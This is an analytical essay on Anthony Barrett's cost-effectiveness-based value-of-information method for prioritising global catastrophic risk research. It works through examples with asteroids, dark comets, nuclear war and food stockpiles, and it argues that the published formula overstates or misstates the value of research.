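# Anthony Barrett's value-of-information method for choosing global catastrophic risk research

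## What it means to put a value on research about catastrophes

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that could seriously harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Nuclear war and pandemics are the usual present-day examples. Most lists also include climate change, asteroid impacts and accidents with new technologies such as artificial intelligence. Definitions of global catastrophe vary. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, takes it to mean the collapse of modern global civilization, while some others in the field look only at human extinction.

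A funder who wants to reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR) can buy something that lowers it directly, such as a vaccine stockpile, a food reserve or a system for deflecting asteroids. Or the funder can first pay for research into which risks are large and which measures work, and then spend the rest of the money better. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) offers a method for deciding how much to spend on each. It starts from a gap in the earlier literature. Many authors had argued that reducing GCR should be one of society's highest priorities, but a funder who accepts this still does not know what to buy.

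Anthony Barrett came to the problem from risk and policy analysis, after a PhD program in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Seth Baum writes in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that he and Barrett first discussed starting a new organization at the 2010 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. They launched it in 2011 as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank. Barrett was its director of research until he took a post at the US Department of Homeland Security, and he later worked on AI risk management standards at UC Berkeley.

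Barrett is the only author of the 2017 paper in *Decision Analysis*, but he and Baum wrote an earlier version together for Advances in Decision Analysis, a conference at Georgetown University in June 2014. Decision Science News' *Advances in Decision Analysis Conference, June 16-18, 2014, Washington, DC* describes the event as the first stand-alone conference of the Decision Analysis Society. The audience there already knew the tool that Barrett and Baum wanted to adapt.

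### The value of information

The value of information is the most a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. An example with two projects shows how to calculate it.

Suppose a funder must pick one of two projects, each costing $10 million. Project A yields $10 million of benefit for certain. Project B yields either $2 million or $16 million, with equal probability. B averages $9 million, so without more information the funder picks A.

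Now suppose that research reveals B's true yield before the funder commits. Half the time, B yields $16 million and the funder switches to it. Otherwise, B yields only $2 million, so the funder stays with A and gets $10 million. The research therefore raises the expected benefit from $10 million to $13 million, the average of $16 million and $10 million. This $3 million increase is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The projects' cost doesn't affect the EVPI, because the funder pays $10 million either way.

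If Vᵢ stands for the uncertain value of option i, and E for an average over everything that might turn out to be true, the general formula is

EVPI = E[maxᵢ Vᵢ] − maxᵢ E[Vᵢ].

The first term describes a funder who learns the true values before choosing, and the second describes one who must choose using only averages. EVPI is never negative because a funder who learns the true values can still make the choice they would have made without them.

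All of the $3 million comes from the cases in which the funder switches. If B instead yielded either $2 million or $9 million, the funder would still be uncertain about B, but A would win in both cases, so perfect information would be worth nothing. If B yielded either $20 million or $2 billion, the funder would choose B straight away, and perfect information would again be worth nothing, even though the two possible yields differ by almost $2 billion.

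Nearly everything about catastrophes is uncertain, but a poorly understood risk is not automatically a good subject for research. On the standard calculation, a study has value only if some result it might plausibly produce would move money from one measure to another. Barrett draws this as a decision tree. The first choice is whether to pay for research, and the second, made with or without its results, is whether to invest in reducing a risk that may be high or low.

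### Perfect and imperfect information

Real research usually gives imperfect information, which reduces uncertainty without removing it. In the original choice between projects A and B, B yields either $2 million or $16 million. If a study of B gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, then after a favorable report B has an 80% chance of yielding $16 million and a 20% chance of yielding $2 million. The average is $13.2 million, so the funder switches to B. After an unfavorable report, the funder stays with A. The two reports are equally likely, so the expected benefit with the study is $11.6 million, and the study is worth $1.6 million, a little over half of the EVPI.

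| How often the study is right | Expected benefit ($ million) | Value of the study ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 0 |

The study can be more accurate than a coin toss and still have no value. If its accuracy is below about 57%, even a favorable report leaves B's average under $10 million, so the funder would pick A whatever the study found.

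EVPI is therefore an upper limit on the value of any study, since "research cannot produce better-than-perfect information", as Barrett and Baum (2017) write in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*. The funder in the example can refuse any study of B that costs more than $3 million without assessing its quality. The limit is much less help in deciding which studies to accept. A $1 million study is well below the limit but is still a bad purchase if it is right only 70% of the time.

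Barrett acknowledges that the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) cannot be used to predict how much a specific piece of research will reduce uncertainty, and the paper's numerical results are all for perfect information. He calls the extension to imperfect information straightforward. Mathematically it is, because the model needs only one more step, to simulate what the funder would believe after an inconclusive study. Estimating how accurate a study would be is probably harder. Past cases can be used to estimate the accuracy of a medical test, but there are no past cases for a study of, say, how civilization would cope with several years of failed harvests.

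### The price of a global catastrophe

The two projects were easy to compare because their benefits were in dollars. The benefit of measures against global catastrophe is a lower probability that the catastrophe happens. To express this benefit in dollars, an analyst has to multiply the reduction in probability by the loss that the catastrophe would cause. Barrett thought the usual calculation failed at this step.

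Suppose two measures against catastrophe, A and B, cost the same. A cuts the annual probability by 10 in a million for certain, and B cuts it by either 2 or 16 in a million, with equal chance. Perfect information would let the funder choose B only when it is the better measure, which gains an extra reduction of 3 in a million on average. The published estimates that Barrett cites for the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. At $10 billion, the extra reduction is worth $30,000 a year. Barrett and Baum also cite a figure of $600 trillion for human extinction, from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, and at that value the reduction is worth $1.8 billion a year. At infinity the formula fails, because subtracting one infinite quantity from another has no defined result.

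So a funder could justify almost any research budget by picking a loss figure from the literature. Some of the spread comes from definitions. Barrett takes the low end of his range, $10 billion, from a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe that book as setting a minimum threshold for global catastrophe between 10,000 and 10 million deaths or between $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage. The $10 billion falls within that band, so it looks more like a threshold for global catastrophe than an estimate of the loss of civilization, and it is probably too low for the events Barrett considers.

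The high end depends on how much of the future a catastrophe could destroy. Baum and Barrett point out that Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and that a lasting civilization could also spread into space and support far more people than Earth can. A catastrophe that permanently ended civilization would remove all of that. They add that physics does not rule out a future of infinite value. If such a future has any probability above zero, the expected loss is infinite too. Readers who give less weight to distant generations, or who distrust calculations with infinities, will not accept this. The disagreement is about ethics and cosmology, and a funder choosing between a telescope and a grain reserve has to decide before it is resolved.

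Government agencies have a standard way to price deaths, the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the dollar figure they use for preventing one expected death. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

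Barrett avoids the VSL because equating lives with dollars may be inappropriate at the scale of a global catastrophe, but he does not develop the point much further. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year. The VSL describes how people trade money against small personal risks, so it is of little use for valuing a loss that would also destroy the economy in which they earn the money. It also leaves out everyone not yet born, who account for most of the value in the argument about the future.

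Barrett's second objection to full pricing is more practical. To add up the damage, an analyst would need to know the direct effects of the event, how the public would react, and how much stress civilization can absorb before it collapses, all of which are very uncertain.

Some writers still value catastrophic risks in dollars. Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* argued that a simple cost-benefit framework could usefully assess risks such as asteroid impacts and bioterrorism, a claim that Parson (2007) examines critically in *The Big One*. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck use society's willingness to pay. Their *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when it treats each of several possible catastrophes in isolation, and their *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* brings deaths into the same kind of model. Barrett agrees with them that catastrophes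 belong in one analysis, but does not assign dollar values.

Barrett's method instead uses cost-effectiveness, which here means the reduction in the annual probability of global catastrophe per dollar spent. If two measures each cost $1 billion, one that cuts the probability by 10 in a million is better than one that cuts it by 5 in a million, whether the catastrophe would cost $10 billion or $600 trillion. The size of the loss multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, provided that every global catastrophe counts as equally bad. Baum and Barrett concede that the cancellation is debatable if the loss is infinite. Barrett's formula, the cost-effectiveness-based expected value of perfect information (CEEVPI), converts a gain in cost-effectiveness into the most that research is worth in dollars.

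### Fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation

Calculating cost-effectiveness still requires an estimate of the total probability of catastrophe, with and without each measure. Barrett organizes that estimate with a fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to produce a failure. The failure, here "global catastrophe", is at the top. Below it are the events that could cause it, joined by logic gates. An OR gate means any one of the events is enough, while an AND gate means all of them have to happen. In Barrett's tree, a large asteroid impact and a large nuclear war are under an OR gate because either alone could cause a global catastrophe. A small impact and a small nuclear war might also cause one if both happened, so they are under an AND gate.

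If the events are independent, the gates translate into arithmetic. For an OR gate with event probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that at least one event happens is

p_total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If two independent events have probabilities of 1% and 2%, an OR gate gives 2.98% and an AND gate gives 0.02%. The tree also shows which branches a measure affects. Asteroid deflection lowers the probability on one branch, while a food stockpile could help people survive either an impact or a nuclear war, so an analyst who looked only at asteroids would undervalue the stockpile.

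The inputs to such a tree are uncertain. Nobody knows the annual probability of nuclear war, so Barrett enters a range of plausible values, with some more likely than others. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value at random for every uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (10,000 in Barrett's model). The distribution of results shows how uncertain the answer is, given the uncertainty in the inputs.

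The same draws can be used to estimate EVPI. Suppose that project B from the first example could yield any amount between $2 million and $16 million, all equally likely. In each draw, the computer records the larger of B's yield and A's certain $10 million. Over many draws, the recorded values average about $11.3 million. A funder without research would still choose A and expect $10 million, so perfect information is now worth about $1.3 million. B has the same average and extremes as before, but most of its possible yields are now closer to $10 million, where the wrong choice costs less.

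## How Barrett's formula works and where its derivation fails

Barrett's formula uses the probabilities in the fault tree to calculate the most, in dollars, that a funder should pay for research. Most of the steps are ordinary risk analysis, but one contains an algebra mistake that can make the answer several times too large. The formula also assumes that the funder will always buy something, which causes a separate problem.

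### From probabilities to cost-effectiveness

Barrett calculates the total annual probability of catastrophe with the OR-gate formula, 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over every type of catastrophe. This is correct only if the catastrophes are independent. If a nuclear war would shut down the telescopes that track asteroids, for example, preventing the war would also lower the asteroid risk, but the formula leaves that benefit out. Barrett says an analyst can add a branch to the tree for any interaction that matters, such as a war and an impact at around the same time. He admits that this could take a lot of work and that some interactions would stay outside the model. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most economic models still treat hazards independently.

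In the derivation, Barrett replaces the product with the sum of the probabilities, which causes little error when the probabilities are small. With annual probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the sum is too high by 1 in 10 billion.

Risk is probability times loss. If X is the loss from a global catastrophe, the cost-effectiveness of measure i is

CEᵢ = (p₀ − pᵢ)X / cᵢ,

where p₀ is the annual probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything new, pᵢ is the probability with the measure in place, and cᵢ is what the measure costs. X is the same for every measure, so a comparison needs only (p₀ − pᵢ)/cᵢ.

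X cancels because Barrett uses a yes-or-no threshold. An event whose consequences pass the threshold is a global catastrophe and counts as a loss of X, and anything smaller counts as zero. The threshold has the advantage of putting prevention and preparation on one scale. Deflecting an asteroid makes an impact less likely and a food reserve makes it less harmful, but both lower the probability of passing the threshold.

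With a threshold of one billion deaths, a food reserve that cuts the toll of a nuclear winter from six billion to two billion scores zero, even though it saves far more lives than one that cuts the toll from 1.1 billion to 0.9 billion and gets full credit. Barrett agrees that decisions should favor preventing the larger catastrophes, and he recommends repeating the analysis with different thresholds. He also argues that adding up the full damage would be even harder. That seems a fair defense for a first ranking of measures, but varying the threshold doesn't measure how much worse extinction is than a collapse from which people recover. Baum and Barrett later drew separate trajectories for extinction, survival without recovery, and recovery, and they list the single X as a limitation.

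The formula also treats the probabilities as fixed over time. A measure that cuts the annual probability by 10 in a million for five years scores the same as one that does so for fifty years at the same total cost. Barrett calls this a simplification and suggests working out the effects of timing separately, then building them into the values of pᵢ. This would work if, for example, every pᵢ were an average over the same century. A risk that is changing quickly needs more care, because a measure that takes effect late may miss the most dangerous years.

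### The point of indifference

Barrett's decision rule is to choose the combination of measures and research that gives the largest expected risk reduction per dollar, "at whatever total cost". Research costs money and doesn't lower any risk by itself, so under this rule it is worthwhile only if it leads the funder to a better measure. Barrett defines the worth of research, w, as the price at which the funder is indifferent between buying it and going without. At that price, the measure chosen with research, with w added to its cost, is exactly as cost-effective as the measure chosen without research.

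Take the earlier measures A and B, at $10 million each. A delivers 10 units of risk reduction for certain and B either 2 or 16, where one unit is one in a million off the annual probability of catastrophe. Without research, the funder picks A and gets 1 unit per million dollars. With perfect information, the average rises to 13 units, for $10 million plus the cost of the research. Indifference therefore means

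13 / (10 + w) = 1,

so w is $3 million. This equals the EVPI in the version with dollar benefits. The two agree because paying $10 million for A's 10 units amounts to pricing each unit at $1 million.

Barrett solves the general condition for w and gets

CEEVPI = E[ c_sᵇ × (p₀ᵃ − p_sᵃ) / (p₀ᵇ − p_sᵇ) − c_sᵃ ].

The superscripts b and a mean before and after research, and s is the most cost-effective option at that stage. The symbols are:

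- c_sᵇ is the cost of the pre-research choice, and p₀ᵇ − p_sᵇ is the risk reduction it achieves.
- c_sᵃ is the cost of the measure chosen after research, and p₀ᵃ − p_sᵃ is the risk reduction that measure achieves.
- E is the average over all the Monte Carlo draws.

The formula multiplies the cost of the pre-research choice by the ratio of the risk the new choice removes to the risk the old one removes, then subtracts the cost of the new choice. If B delivers 16 units, the gain is 10 × 16/10 − 10, or $6 million. If B delivers 2, the funder stays with A and the gain is zero. The average is again $3 million.

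### The average of a ratio is not the ratio of averages

The formula gives the right answer there because the denominator, A's risk reduction, is certain. In the next example, which is not from Barrett's paper, it is uncertain. Both measures cost $10 million. A now cuts risk by either 2 or 18 units, with equal probability, and B cuts it by 9 units for certain.

A averages 10 units, so the funder picks A before research and again expects 1 unit per million dollars. With perfect information, the funder gets 18 units from A half the time and 9 units from B the other half, an average of 13.5. The indifference condition is 13.5/(10 + w) = 1, so w is $3.5 million.

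Barrett evaluates the final formula separately for each Monte Carlo iteration, using that iteration's sampled values. If A delivers 18 units, the funder keeps A and the result is zero. If A delivers 2 units, the funder switches to B and the formula gives 10 × 9/2 − 10, or $35 million. The average is $17.5 million, five times the amount that satisfies the condition the formula is supposed to solve.

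The error comes from recalculating the price of risk reduction in every draw. When A delivers only 2 units for its $10 million, each unit costs $5 million, so the formula values B's 9 units at $45 million. But the funder chose A at an expected price of $1 million per unit and never agreed to pay $5 million.

The size of the error depends on how badly A might turn out. In the table below, A always averages 10 units, B always delivers 9, and both cost $10 million.

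| Possible risk reduction from A (units) | w from the indifference condition ($ million) | Final formula, draw by draw ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 or 12 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 5 or 15 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 or 18 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 or 19 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 0.1 or 19.9 | 4.45 | 445 |

If A could deliver any amount from 0 to 20 units, all equally likely, the indifference condition would give about $2 million, but the formula's true average would be infinite. A simulation would still produce a finite number, but that number would depend on the few draws in which A delivered almost nothing.

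The error can also go the other way. Suppose A delivers 5 units when B delivers 0, and 15 when B delivers 18, perhaps because both act on the same poorly understood hazard. The funder switches only when A delivers 15, and the formula gives $1 million instead of the correct $1.5 million. So there is no simple correction factor for a published result.

In the appendix, Barrett justifies moving averages in and out of the ratios on the grounds that the operations are linear and that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated. But dividing by an uncertain quantity isn't linear. Zero correlation makes the average of a product equal to the product of the averages, but it doesn't make the average of a ratio equal to the ratio of the averages. In the example where A delivers 2 or 18 units, the costs are fixed, so they aren't correlated with anything, and the formula still fails. It fails because it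 divides one risk reduction by another, which the assumption about costs and probabilities doesn't address.

Uncertain costs cause another problem earlier in Barrett's derivation, which treats the average ratio of risk reduction to cost as equal to the average reduction divided by the average cost. The two can differ. For example, suppose a measure removes 10 units of risk and is equally likely to cost $5 million or $15 million. The average of its two possible ratios is 1.33 units per million dollars, but its average reduction divided by its average cost is 1.

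Health economists had encountered this problem two decades earlier. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, compared the average of the cost-effectiveness ratios with the ratio of average cost to average effect. They found that the ratio of averages follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, while the average of the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

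Charity evaluators have made the same mistake. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, describes a $10,000 program that saves 1, 100 or 199 lives with equal chance. It saves 100 lives on average, at $100 each, but the average of the three possible costs per life is about $3,400. Commenters pointed out that dividing average cost by average lives saved isn't always right either. A funder with a fixed budget who can repeat a program as often as the money allows should use the average number of lives saved per dollar, and the post's author came to agree. A defender of Barrett's starting condition could use this argument, since the condition averages risk reduction per dollar. But the argument fits poorly with a project like an asteroid deflection system, which a funder builds once at whatever it turns out to cost. It also doesn't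 justify the final formula, which puts the uncertain benefit in the denominator.

The repair is simple. Barrett's own derivation passes through a line in which every quantity is already an average:

w = E[c_sᵇ] × E[p₀ᵃ − p_sᵃ] / E[p₀ᵇ − p_sᵇ] − E[c_sᵃ].

Averaging first and dividing afterwards gives the correct $3.5 million in the example, and the analyst can use the same 10,000 draws. Barrett's published results, $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it, come from dividing draw by draw.

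### The option of buying nothing

Even with the averages corrected, the formula still mishandles the option of doing nothing. That option costs nothing and removes no risk, so its cost-effectiveness is zero divided by zero, which Barrett scores as zero. Any measure that lowers the probability of catastrophe even slightly scores higher, however much it costs. Research can therefore show that the funder should keep the money only if it finds that every measure is useless or harmful.

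When there is only one measure to consider, the choices before and after research are always the same, so the formula gives research a value of zero however uncertain the risk is. Yet Barrett's decision tree has only one measure, and learning that the risk is low could save its whole cost.

Standard value-of-information analysis handles this with net benefit. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as λY − C, where Y is the health gain from a policy, C is its cost, and λ is the most the decision maker would pay for one unit of gain. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a policy must have a positive net benefit to be preferred to it. The UK's health technology assessor, NICE, uses a λ of around £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in good health. An earlier paper, *Net Health Benefits*, proposed this approach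 as an alternative to analyzing uncertainty in ratios. Net benefit also avoids the averaging problem because it doesn't divide by an uncertain effect.

The benefit can be measured in units other than money. Jackson and colleagues give an example in which halving pollution from transport would prevent an expected 375 strokes a year, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800. The decision maker will adopt the policy only if it prevents more than 500, a threshold chosen to reflect the policy's costs and harms. On current information the decision maker would reject the policy, but research has value because it might show that the true number is above 500.

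The same method applies to the two catastrophe measures that cost $10 million each. A removes either 2 or 18 units, and B removes 9. Suppose the funder can buy A, B or nothing.

| Value of one unit of risk reduction ($ million) | Best choice before research | Value of perfect information ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0 |
| 0.8 | Nothing | 2.2 |
| 1 | A or nothing (equally good) | 4.0 |
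| 2 | A | 7.0 |
| 10 | A | 35.0 |

Barrett's indifference condition gives $3.5 million in every row because it doesn't include the value of a unit. At $0.5 million per unit, neither measure is worth its cost even if A delivers 18 units, so no research result could change the decision. At $1 million per unit, the correct value is $4 million, slightly more than Barrett's figure, because if A turns out badly, an informed funder would buy nothing rather than pay $10 million for B and get $9 million of benefit.

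The indifference condition also makes research look more valuable when the measures are more expensive. If A and B cost $100 million each and did no more good than before, w would rise from $3.5 million to $35 million. That is right for a funder who will buy one of them regardless, but one who would buy neither at the higher price has no reason to pay more for the research and may have no use for it at all.

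Barrett also writes that the formula can give research a positive value even when the best option is expected to stay the same. This is true if the best option might change. If it is certain to stay the same, the research has no value for this decision, and the formula gives zero in every draw.

### Whether to put a price on catastrophe

Barrett wanted to avoid "implicitly equating lives and dollars". But putting a dollar value on research requires an exchange rate between dollars and risk, and his method takes that rate from the cost of the pre-research choice. In the example, the rate is $1 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and the reduction lasts one year, that prevents 8,000 expected deaths at $125 each. The numbers are invented, but any real application would also imply a price per life. That price would depend on the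 cost of the best available measure, and nobody would have chosen it as a value for human life.

Some economists explicitly put a price on life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even without counting future generations. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

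This answers one of Barrett's objections to pricing the loss, that published estimates of it run up to infinity. Counting only people alive today, at a fixed value per life, gives a large but finite number, enough to show that some spending is worthwhile. It also allows a comparison with other uses of public money, which a ranking by risk reduction per dollar does not. Chevalier (2025), discussing the paper in *Existential AI risk*, calls its core conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible" but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending.

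The objection about scale is still serious, since few people could pay more than a year's income to avoid a 1% risk. Estimates that include future generations also depend heavily on ethical assumptions. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* estimates the monetary value of halving all non-natural catastrophic risks over the next century. That value depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The baseline rate is zero, but the authors acknowledge that the right rate is disputed.

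Barrett describes cost-effectiveness as a partial valuation. It is probably the better choice for ranking measures against each other, because it needs no agreement about the far future or the value of a life. For deciding how many dollars to spend on research, though, a range of explicit prices would serve a funder better than the single price implicit in the formula. The funder could calculate the value of research at several prices, as in the table above, and see whether the decision changes. A funder who won't name any price can still work in units of risk. In the example, perfect information raises the expected reduction from 10 units to 13.5 for the same $10 million. The funder can use such figures to rank research projects, but not to tell whether any of them is worth its cost.

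## The worked example of asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war

Barrett applies the method to one example, a choice between a system for finding and deflecting asteroids and a year's supply of food for everyone on Earth. Barrett calls the model notional, meaning that its numbers illustrate the method and are not meant as advice. The numbers are simple enough to check by hand, and checking them reveals problems that are not apparent from the two main results.

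### Three risks and two measures

The first risk is an impact by a visible asteroid or comet, meaning one bright enough for telescopes to track long before it could hit. Barrett assumes that an object at least 1 km across strikes about once every 300,000 years, and that surveys have missed 15% of the visible ones. He treats the objects already found as harmless, so the annual probability is 15% of 1 in 300,000, or 0.5 in a million.

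The second risk is dark comets, which Barrett calls Damocloids. They reflect so little light that telescopes may not see them until they are already heading for Earth. Astronomers now use the term "dark comet" differently, for an object that moves irregularly, as comets do, but has no visible tail or coma (JPL, *NASA Study Finds Near-Earth Asteroid Is Actually Comet*, 2026). Barrett relies on a 2008 chapter by the astronomer Bill Napier, who thought the hazard might be negligible or might more than double the estimates based on visible objects. The model therefore treats every impact rate from zero to four times 1 in 300,000 as equally likely.

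Barrett then multiplies both impact rates by a factor between 0.5 and 2, most likely 1, because the US National Research Council had estimated that impact intervals were uncertain by about a factor of two. The factor averages 1.17, so it also raises both risks slightly.

For nuclear war, Barrett uses an annual probability between zero and 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000. He describes this as an extremely simple estimate.

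| Risk | Possible annual probability (in a million) | Average (in a million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible asteroids and comets | 0.25 to 1 | 0.58 |
| Dark comets | 0 to 27 | 7.8 |
| Nuclear war | 0 to 1,000 | 367 |

Asteroid tracking and redirection costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. It removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible objects, with all values in that range equally likely, and does not reduce the risk from dark comets or nuclear war. The low end allows for the possibility that the asteroids nobody has found yet are the hardest to find.

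The food stockpile reduces each of the three risks by between 10% and 90%, because an impact and a nuclear war would both cut food production. Barrett prices it at $0.70 per person per day, roughly what the world's poorest people spend on food. Feeding 7 billion people for one year would cost $1.8 trillion at that price. He also includes the options of buying both measures or neither.

### Why nuclear war reverses the choice

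On average, each measure removes half of the risks it affects. If one unit again means a reduction of one in a million in the annual probability of catastrophe, the average scores are easy to recalculate.

| Measure | Average risk removed (units) | Cost ($ billion) | Units per $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking, with or without nuclear war | 0.29 | 7.5 | 0.039 |
| Stockpile, with nuclear war | 187.5 | 1,800 | 0.104 |
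| Stockpile, without nuclear war | 4.2 | 1,800 | 0.0023 |

These match Barrett's published figures. Tracking scores 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar in both versions. The stockpile scores 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ with nuclear war in the model and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ without it. The two together score almost the same as the stockpile alone, because tracking adds only 0.4% to the cost.

The funder should buy a food stockpile if the analysis covers nuclear war, and asteroid tracking if it doesn't. Nuclear war makes up about 98% of the total risk in the model, so leaving it out removes nearly all of the stockpile's benefit but none of its cost, with everything about asteroids unchanged. An agency that studied only asteroids and comets could calculate everything correctly and still reject the measure that a broader analysis would choose. This is the paper's best argument for assessing catastrophic risks together, and it doesn't depend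 on the value-of-information formula. The model isn't comprehensive either, since it leaves out pandemics, in which Barrett points out that stored food might also help.

The reversal depends on a rough guess about nuclear war. The stockpile is better than tracking only if the average annual probability of a nuclear catastrophe is above about 1.3 in 10,000. Barrett's average is 3.7 in 10,000 because his distribution has a long upper tail. His most likely value is 1 in 10,000, and at that value tracking would be better.

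In the model, every nuclear war also counts as a global catastrophe, although the estimates behind the range are for nuclear war itself. If only a third of nuclear wars passed the threshold, tracking would be the slightly better choice.

### Where the $2 billion and the $400 million come from

Barrett's simulation uses 10,000 draws, spread evenly over the range of each input. When nuclear war is included, the stockpile has a 0.8 probability of being the most cost-effective measure, and tracking has a 0.2 probability. Without nuclear war, the probabilities are 0.001 for the stockpile and 0.999 for tracking. Using his CEEVPI formula, Barrett estimates the value of perfect information at $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

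Barrett attributes these values largely to the huge uncertainties about the risks and about how well the measures work. But only the draws in which the best measure changes contribute to them. The calculations in the rest of this section are a reconstruction from the published inputs and do not appear in the paper.

When the funder switches, the formula multiplies the cost of the new measure by its proportional advantage over the old one. For example, if tracking turns out to be twice as cost-effective as the stockpile, the advantage is 100% and that draw adds $7.5 billion. Working backwards from the published results gives the average advantage.

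| | With nuclear war | Without nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-research choice | Stockpile | Tracking |
| Share of draws that switch | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| CEEVPI | $2 billion | $400 million |
| Average value per switching draw | $10 billion | $400 billion |
| Cost of the new measure | $7.5 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Implied average advantage | 133% | 22% |

The $400 million therefore comes from about ten draws out of 10,000. In each of them, a funder who was about to spend $7.5 billion spends $1.8 trillion instead because of the research, and risk reduction per dollar improves by 22% on average. Another set of 10,000 draws might easily contain seven or thirteen such cases, so the result would be unreliable even if the formula were right.

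Averaging before dividing, instead of dividing draw by draw, changes both results drastically.

In the version without nuclear war, the funder expects to pay $7.5 billion for tracking's 0.29 units, or about $26 billion per unit. The stockpile can remove at most 25 units, if dark comets are as frequent, and the food as effective, as the model allows. At $26 billion each, those units are worth about $640 billion, but the stockpile costs $1.8 trillion. Every switch from tracking to the stockpile therefore loses more than $1 trillion. The funder switches in one draw in a thousand, so the value of perfect information is between −$1.2 billion and −$1.6 billion.

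The result is negative, which a true EVPI can never be, because Barrett's rule makes the funder buy whichever measure has the better ratio in each draw, whatever the cost. Even at its best, the stockpile removes only about a third as much risk per dollar as the funder originally expected from tracking. It has the better ratio in those ten draws because tracking's ratio is even worse.

A funder who had to buy one of the two, and who valued them at the original $26 billion per unit, would stay with tracking in every draw, so perfect information would be worth nothing. It becomes valuable if the funder may also keep the money. Suppose tracking is worth, on average, exactly the $7.5 billion it costs. Learning in advance how much risk it would remove is then worth about $1.7 billion, because the funder could cancel it whenever it turned out to be worth less than its cost. That is more than four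 times the published figure, and all of it comes from the option to keep the money, which Barrett's formula values at zero.

With nuclear war included, the correction instead raises the value of the research, from Barrett's $2 billion to roughly $250–300 billion. The funder could pay that much for the research and still get the original amount of risk reduction per dollar. In the one draw in five where the funder switches from food to tracking, spending falls by almost $1.8 trillion. Average spending drops by about 20%, but average risk reduction drops by only about 6%, because most of the switches happen when the stockpile would have done little good.

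The larger number makes sense for someone about to spend $1.8 trillion on food, since even a modest chance of learning that the food isn't needed would be worth a great deal. It means little for a funder with no such plan. Either way, the published $2 billion isn't an upper limit on the value of research.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The $7.5 billion cost covers 30 years of tracking, while the $1.8 trillion covers a single purchase of food, with nothing for storage or replacement. The model divides the reduction in annual probability by each cost, so the comparison is fair only if the food also protects people for about 30 years. If the food had to be bought three times in that period, with no money recovered, its score with nuclear war included would fall to 0.035 units per billion dollars, just below the score for tracking.

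Barrett says that stockpiled food should keep close to its purchase value, because people can eat it when fresh supplies replace it. His model nevertheless counts the full $1.8 trillion price as a cost. If spoilage and storage used up less than about 6% of that price over the whole 30 years, the net cost would be below about $107 billion, and the stockpile would beat tracking whether or not the analysis included nuclear war. A loss that small seems unlikely, but a net cost well below $1.8 trillion seems plausible. A little research on the net cost of storing grain would probably help more than the same amount on any other input.

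Without nuclear war, tracking is more cost-effective than the stockpile, but it leaves more than 96% of the impact risk in place, almost all of it from dark comets. The stockpile removes about 14 times as much risk as tracking, at 240 times the cost. Barrett suggests buying the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the budget runs out or the risk is low enough. That is sensible, but it uses the ranking only to decide the order of purchases. Whether to buy the stockpile as well depends on the budget or the risk target, and the example specifies neither.

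The asteroid inputs were already dated in 2017, and Barrett says that the example doesn't try to reflect the latest surveys. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km and expected to find about 50 more, so roughly 5% were still undiscovered, compared with Barrett's 15%. Using 5% would cut tracking's score by almost two-thirds, but tracking would still beat the stockpile about six to one without nuclear war. With tracking less useful, the same ten draws would show a much larger advantage for the stockpile, and CEEVPI would rise from $400 million to more than $4 billion, so the formula makes further research over ten times as valuable after most of the missing asteroids have been found.

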